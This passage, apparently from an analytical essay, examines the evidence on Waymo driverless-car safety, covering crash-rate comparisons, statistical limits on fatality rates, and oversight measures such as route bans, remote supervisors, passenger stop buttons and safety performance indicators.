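In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues' without the correction. They used the rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the San Francisco result depends heavily on this weighting.

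Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. A comparison less favorable to Waymo uses every injury crash the company counts and the unadjusted human rates of Teoh and colleagues. It still shows 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars in the four cities.

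Streetsblog USA also considers the human benchmark far too low. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating the average does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo replies that it measures the effect on today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are sound. In Waymo's newest study, 53% of the avoided injury crashes fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when tired and drunk drivers are more common, so the cars' advantage over a rested driver in daylight is probably smaller.

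Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims, and their results partly answer the related objection that Waymo's cars are newer than most. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers of latest-generation vehicles.

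Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

### Why a near miss does not count

A crash rate combines how many hazards a car meets, how many it notices and how often each kind ends badly. If a car meets $h$ hazardous states per million miles and detects a share $d$ of them, its crash rate is

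$$C = h\,[(1-d)\,q_u + d\,q_r]$$

where $q_u$ is the probability that an undetected hazardous state ends in a crash, and $q_r$ is the same probability for a detected one. Waymo publishes $C$ but not the other terms.

$q_u$ depends largely on luck. Suppose a fleet has 10 undetected hazardous states per million miles, and 5% of them injure somebody. That is 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with 50 such states, 1% of which injure somebody, has the same injury rate even though it misses five times as many hazards, perhaps because other drivers braked in time.

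The crash rate still sets an upper limit. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so even if every one of them came from a hazard that the software missed, the rate of undetected hazardous states could not exceed $0.67/q_u$:

| Chance that an undetected hazardous state injures somebody | Most such states per million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 67 |
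| 1 in 10,000 | 6,700 |

The low crash rate is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom miss hazards that usually hurt people, such as a pedestrian directly ahead. It is very weak evidence that they seldom miss closed work zones and stopped school buses, where the path ahead is usually clear even though the car should not be there. The three cars that entered the closure on Route 101 were all in hazardous states, but none of them added to Waymo's crash statistics.

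The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. That matches police data, which do not count vehicles that others avoid hitting. But the moped rider who fell in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco in January 2024 would therefore not have counted, even if badly hurt.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video". That is the right way to judge the overall risk of injury. But a video of a car driving past a stopped school bus records a failure that crash statistics leave out, however many miles they cover.

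### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. If fatal events occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

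A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore still have a true rate of 3 per 100 million.

About 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the distance needed ranges from about 210 to 270 million miles. Waymo has just passed the top of that range, but not without a death. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car had missed a hazard, but the death counts toward the fleet's rate, as it would for a human driver.

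The national average is also a poor match for Waymo's streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. If Waymo has had exactly one, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate, but if it has had two, the limit rises to 2.3, above the human rate.

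One crash would thus change the answer, and the available counts miss the early months of 2025. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles up to December 2024, and the newspaper's count starts in June 2025. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths human drivers now cause. But the simulated crashes all came from human mistakes, so they could not reveal a failure peculiar to the software, such as dragging someone after misreading a collision.

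For any such failure that has never happened to a Waymo car, the same formula gives an upper limit of about one per 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, one could still happen every five or six months.

### New software, cities and freeways

Even that limit holds only if future driving is like past driving. A software version that has been on the road for six weeks has driven about 24 million miles. If it had caused no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Waymo's cities. Most of the software carries over from one version to the next, so older miles are still relevant, but nobody can say how relevant. Waymo pools data from its releases because smaller samples would have less statistical power, and it relies on separate safety checks before each release. Dr. Slotkin's comparison with a medical trial is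 weakest here, because a drug stays the same during the trial.

The human crash rate used for comparison also varies by city. Waymo's researchers found that drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate in Boston. A fleet in Boston would therefore need 8.4 times as many miles without a death as one in Memphis to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of local drivers. Potter reports that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, but the company's comparison with human drivers covers five, none of which gets much snow.

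Waymo's 95% figure excludes freeways because the company has limited mileage there, so it doesn't address California's finding about freeway work zones. Human drivers are also harder to outperform on freeways, where they have fatal crashes at less than half the rate on surface streets.

Another company's cars may perform quite differently. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

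Waymo's crash record also depends on its staff, not only its software. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning, and its staff choose when to suspend service and which roads to avoid. If a remote agent keeps a car that has misinterpreted its surroundings from setting off, the crash statistics reflect what the car and the agent did together. They cannot show what the car would have done alone, or whether crashes would become more frequent with fewer staff.

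Within these limits, the evidence for a lower overall risk is strong. Undetected hazards would have had to cause about 55 additional serious crashes in Waymo's cities for its cars to be no safer than human drivers, and such crashes are hard to hide. The statistics are much weaker evidence against a failure that is very rare but kills several people, or one that affects many cars at once.

Miles are a poor measure of that last possibility because the formula assumes independent events, and an earthquake or a faulty update could put hundreds of cars in danger at once. A better measure is the number of such emergencies the fleet has been through. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten would end in serious harm, Waymo would need to get through about 30 of them without serious harm.

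## Which designs depend less on the car noticing?

Decisions that people make outside the car, such as which roads it may use, can protect against hazards that the software misses, because they work whether or not the car detects anything. Waymo's crash record already reflects such decisions. On-board monitors, however, depend on the car's own sensors and software.

### Keeping the car away

The simplest way to narrow a car's operational design domain is to remove roads from the map it uses to plan routes. If engineers remove freeways, the car will not drive into a freeway work zone, even if it detects cones poorly. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the areas the manufacturers have declared. The department can also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather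 its cars drive, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Freeways are an obvious candidate because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A year later, California banned the cars from its freeways because of construction and police activity.

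Weather limits are less dependable because they require someone to know where the water is. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads with a high flood risk. Two weeks after the recall, it still had to suspend service entirely in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, as SFist (2026) reports. Brettin and colleagues note that SAE's taxonomy tolerates brief driving outside the domain when conditions change suddenly, so a car can end up driving in a cloudburst before anyone withdraws it.

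Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) predicts that the freeway ban will affect routes, journey lengths and the price compared with Uber or Lyft. The ban may also shift some driving to surface streets, where human drivers have more than twice as many fatal crashes per mile as on freeways. A restriction can also remove an escape route. The Waymo cars that blocked a San Francisco on-ramp in April 2024 could not drive round the closure because the only other route was a freeway they were not allowed to use. Restrictions also can't exclude hazards that a company can't tie to a place or a time, such as a cable hanging across a street.

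### Rules that need no diagnosis

In October 2023, a Cruise car moved with a woman underneath it because it had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. A car that stays still after every collision until someone has checked underneath doesn't need to classify the collision correctly. It only needs to detect that it has hit something, which the Cruise car did.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists deciding whether to move a car after a collision among the duties of remote responders. They can decide this safely only if a camera covers the space under the car. Otherwise, a passenger, police officer or roadside worker has to check.

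The delay is probably tolerable. Suppose a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week touches something once every 100,000 miles (an invented rate) and each check takes 15 minutes. Its cars would stand still for 40 checks a week, or 10 hours in total. By comparison, Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the San Francisco power cut, at two minutes or more each, add up to at least 53 hours in one day. The rule would still need exceptions for fires and railway tracks, and for each exception the car would again need some understanding of where it is. The Waymo car in Santa Monica held still on a quiet street, so it provides little evidence about fast roads.

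Another cautious default is to drive slowly wherever a person could be hidden. If the nearest hiding place is a distance $s$ ahead, the car takes $t$ seconds to react and it brakes at $a$, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2as} - at$$

With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car can stop before a gap between parked cars 12 metres ahead if it is driving at up to 22 mph, but only up to 12 mph if the gap is 5 metres ahead. To limit its speed this way, the car has to detect the parked cars, which is much easier than detecting a child behind them. Driving at 12 mph instead of 25 adds about 19 seconds along 200 metres of parked cars. The Waymo car that hit a girl in Santa Monica was doing 17 mph, from which it would need about 8 metres to stop on these assumptions, so either she emerged closer than that or the car took longer to stop.

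On a freeway, a similar rule could cap a car's speed at, say, 15 mph above that of the traffic in the next lane. Marron and colleagues also suggest that a car in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, on the assumption that its own lane is blocked. Both rules rely on the behaviour of other vehicles, so the car doesn't have to read the signs correctly. However, a speed cap would slow cars in carpool lanes, which are supposed to move faster than the jam beside them. Other drivers can also be wrong. In the April 2024 incident, human drivers and other Waymo cars followed the first Waymo car into the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

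### Reports from outside the car

Marron and colleagues write that an automated system "may not always be aware that it is in need of help" and should be able to receive help anyway. A passer-by should be able to warn the car of danger, and a control centre should be able to force it to stop. The power to stop a car can be misused, so a company has to verify who is giving the order.

Police officers are well placed to notice a car's mistakes. Land Line's *Driverless vehicle dodges ticket* (2025) reports that officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn, stopped it and contacted the company. California now requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according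 to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

Four months later, a Waymo car tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the California Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* adds that there was no contact before or after it. The officers may never have tried the direct line, so this does not show that the line failed. As the car edged towards a gap in front of them, they closed the gap with their cruisers. A company has 30 seconds to answer a call, and in that time a car at 65 mph covers almost 900 metres.

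A direct line to the company is more useful for hazards that last, if the company staffs it separately from remote assistance. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests during the power cut had also delayed answers on its first-responder hotline. The cars' requests left the city's dispatchers on hold, a common-cause failure that training first responders does not remove. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 of them by then.

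Road crews could instead send information about closures to the cars. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*, says transportation agencies are already working to send construction information to vehicles through data exchanges. A car with this information does not have to recognise cones to avoid a closure. The method fails when a crew starts early, moves the cones or forgets to update the record, and it would rarely cover a traffic break for debris. Waymo's June repair included better information on planned closures, yet three cars entered one in November. It is unclear whether Waymo's data included that closure.

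Passengers notice quickly when something is badly wrong. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo car drove down a closed freeway lane in May 2026, says it went on for roughly 20 seconds at up to 70 mph (CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*). "No one was picking up," he said, and a Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. A stop button wired to the driving system would have worked without a representative, though only when a passenger is aboard to press it. It should probably trigger a firm but controlled stop, because a panicked passenger could otherwise stop the car in front of a truck.

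After one car makes a mistake, a fleet-wide alert can keep others from repeating it. Waymo cars drove into work zones five times on 19 April 2026, seven times on 18 May and three times on 5 November. If each day's entries had all been at one place and far enough apart in time, an alert after the first would have prevented 12 of the 15. That is an upper limit, since Waymo gives neither the exact places nor the times for April and May. In the 2024 incident, Waymo directed other cars to alternative routes, but six were already stuck.

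The alert must not depend on requests for help, because these cars may send none. A company's computers could check for a car travelling at speed in a lane that no other vehicle has used for ten minutes, or for two calls from passengers on the same stretch of road. Such signs would often be misleading, but the response is only a detour for the cars behind, so a company can tolerate far more false alarms than it could from a monitor that triggers the brakes.

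### Someone watching all the time

A remote supervisor or a safety driver can act on any visible hazard, including one that nobody listed in advance. Watching each of Waymo's 3,000 cars remotely would take 3,000 people at a time instead of about 70. The company could reduce that number by watching only cars on freeways or near schools. People also become less attentive when little happens.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in a paper on road testing, treat the car and its supervisor as one system. Its failure rate is

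$$F = f \times m$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the software fails and $m$ is the share of failures that the supervisor does not handle. They point out that supervision becomes harder as the software improves. Suppose the software improves from one dangerous failure every 100 miles to one every 1,000, while the bored supervisor goes from missing 1% of them to missing 15%. The whole system then gets worse, from one unhandled failure every 10,000 miles to one every 6,700. These are invented figures, but Tempe shows that the danger is real. Even so, a supervisor who misses 15% of failures prevents 85% of them, which is far better than an empty seat.

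Koopman asks what criteria should decide whether a company suspends driverless operation and puts safety drivers back once its cars have provably broken traffic rules. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, which would force a company to stop operating, or to exclude certain conditions, after repeated violations. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though Waymo claims to do better than people. A reader of his post objects that cars that are much safer overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations.

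That objection is a good reason not to ground a whole fleet, but a company can stop operating around schools for two hours a day and keep most of the benefit. A sensible rule would be to bring back safety drivers when a dangerous failure recurs after the company has declared it fixed. They would return in the conditions where it happened and stay until the company can explain the recurrence and has tested the new repair. By that standard, Waymo should have put safety drivers back in its cars around Austin's school buses in late 2025. It should also have restarted its freeway service with safety drivers in June 2026, because the May failures came after it had taken measures against the April ones.

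Test mileage alone isn't enough to decide when to remove the safety drivers again. California requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a robotaxi company can apply for commercial service. If a car entered a closed lane once every million miles on average, it would have a 95% chance of completing the first 50,000 without entering one, so staged lane closures would be a much more revealing test.

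### How to find out that a safety argument is wrong

Companies justify removing the driver with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The main American standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020 and to which Koopman was a principal contributor. It covers the quality of the argument and does not prescribe tests or technology (Mobility Engineering, *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, 2020).

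California's new rules require a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the DMV will evaluate the safety case's substance and may consult outside experts. The DMV rejected some commenters' objection that the requirement goes beyond UL 4600's definition.

Some of the assumptions in a safety case will turn out to be false, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. "Our camera misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an indicator, because it has no threshold for how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate. Edge Case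 Research (2020), Koopman's company at the time, describes indicators as a way to check whether the assumptions are true and whether field data look as expected.

Unlike an on-board monitor, an indicator does not have to guide any single car's actions. Some violations can be detected only afterward, by looking across a whole fleet.

A car that recognises a lane closure and merges correctly without asking for help would violate the assumption "the car asks for help whenever a lane is closed". A more useful claim is that no car enters a closed lane without first asking for help. This claim can be tested by counting silent entries, meaning cars that crossed into a closed lane without first sending a request about it.

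The request log cannot show how often cars entered closed roads without asking for help, because it records only requests. The company needs a list of closures from another source, such as road agencies' records, to compare with its cars' recorded positions and the request log. Police notices and passengers' complaints would add closures that the agencies failed to record. Watching a random 1% of the fleet's video would be a poor substitute, because if cars entered closures seven times without asking for help, it would miss all seven 93% of the time.

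If the claim allows no exceptions, one silent entry refutes it, as the car that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 presumably would have. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing that event on 20 April, the day after the five further entries. An indicator with a threshold of zero, and an agreement to suspend freeway driving once that threshold was exceeded, could have prevented those five if the company had learned of the first one promptly.

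A safety case may instead allow a small rate, such as one silent entry per 10,000 encounters with a closed lane. Suppose the fleet has 20,000 such encounters in a month, so the company expects two silent entries, but it counts seven. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seven or more would be under 0.5%, so the company should reject the claimed rate. But this calculation assumes that the entries are independent. If all seven cars entered the same closure, a manager could call them a single event, which would be well within the allowance. The company should therefore decide beforehand what counts as one event. It could also add a second indicator, with a threshold of zero, for cars that enter a closure after another car in the fleet has done so.

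Practice is less developed than the theory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published template for building such indicators into a safety case. The new figures that California's DMV highlights include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, none of which occurs when a car drives smoothly between two cones. Companies must also report traffic violations, but they can report only the ones they find out about.

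### One closed lane, measure by measure

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 65 mph passes between two cones into a closed freeway lane without detecting the closure. A road crew is working 600 metres further on, about 21 seconds away. In the table, the car brakes hard at 7 m/s², or more gently at 3 m/s² if the passenger presses the stop button. The estimated response times, counted from the cones, are 3 seconds for the safety driver, 3.5 for the remote supervisor and 8 for the passenger. An attentive person might react earlier.

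| Measure | When it acts | Effect on this car |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on freeway driving | Before the trip | Never reaches the cones |
| Live closure data | Before the cones, if the crew has recorded the closure | Changes lane or route |
| Speed cap beside slow traffic | Before the cones, if the next lane is moving at 20 mph | Enters at 35 mph and can stop within 25 metres of detecting a worker |
| Safety driver | After 3 seconds | Stops after about 150 metres |
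| Remote supervisor watching only this car | After 3.5 seconds | Stops after about 160 metres |
| Passenger's stop button | After 8 seconds, if someone is on board | Stops after about 370 metres |
| Police line answered in 30 seconds | After at least 30 seconds | None before it reaches the crew |
| Electronic area closure | Up to 2 minutes after the order | None, unless officials ordered it beforehand |
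| Remote assistance on request | Never | None |
| Fleet-wide alert | After this car's entry | None, but later cars stay away |
| Holding still after a collision | After an impact | May prevent a second injury |
| Safety performance indicator | Once someone has counted the entry | None, but may end the service before the next one |

The remote supervisor's result depends on having only one car to watch. To stop this car before it reaches the crew, the supervisor must look at it within the first 15 seconds. A supervisor who checks 20 cars in turn for two seconds each has a 38% chance of looking in time, and would then have to recognise the closed lane at a glance.
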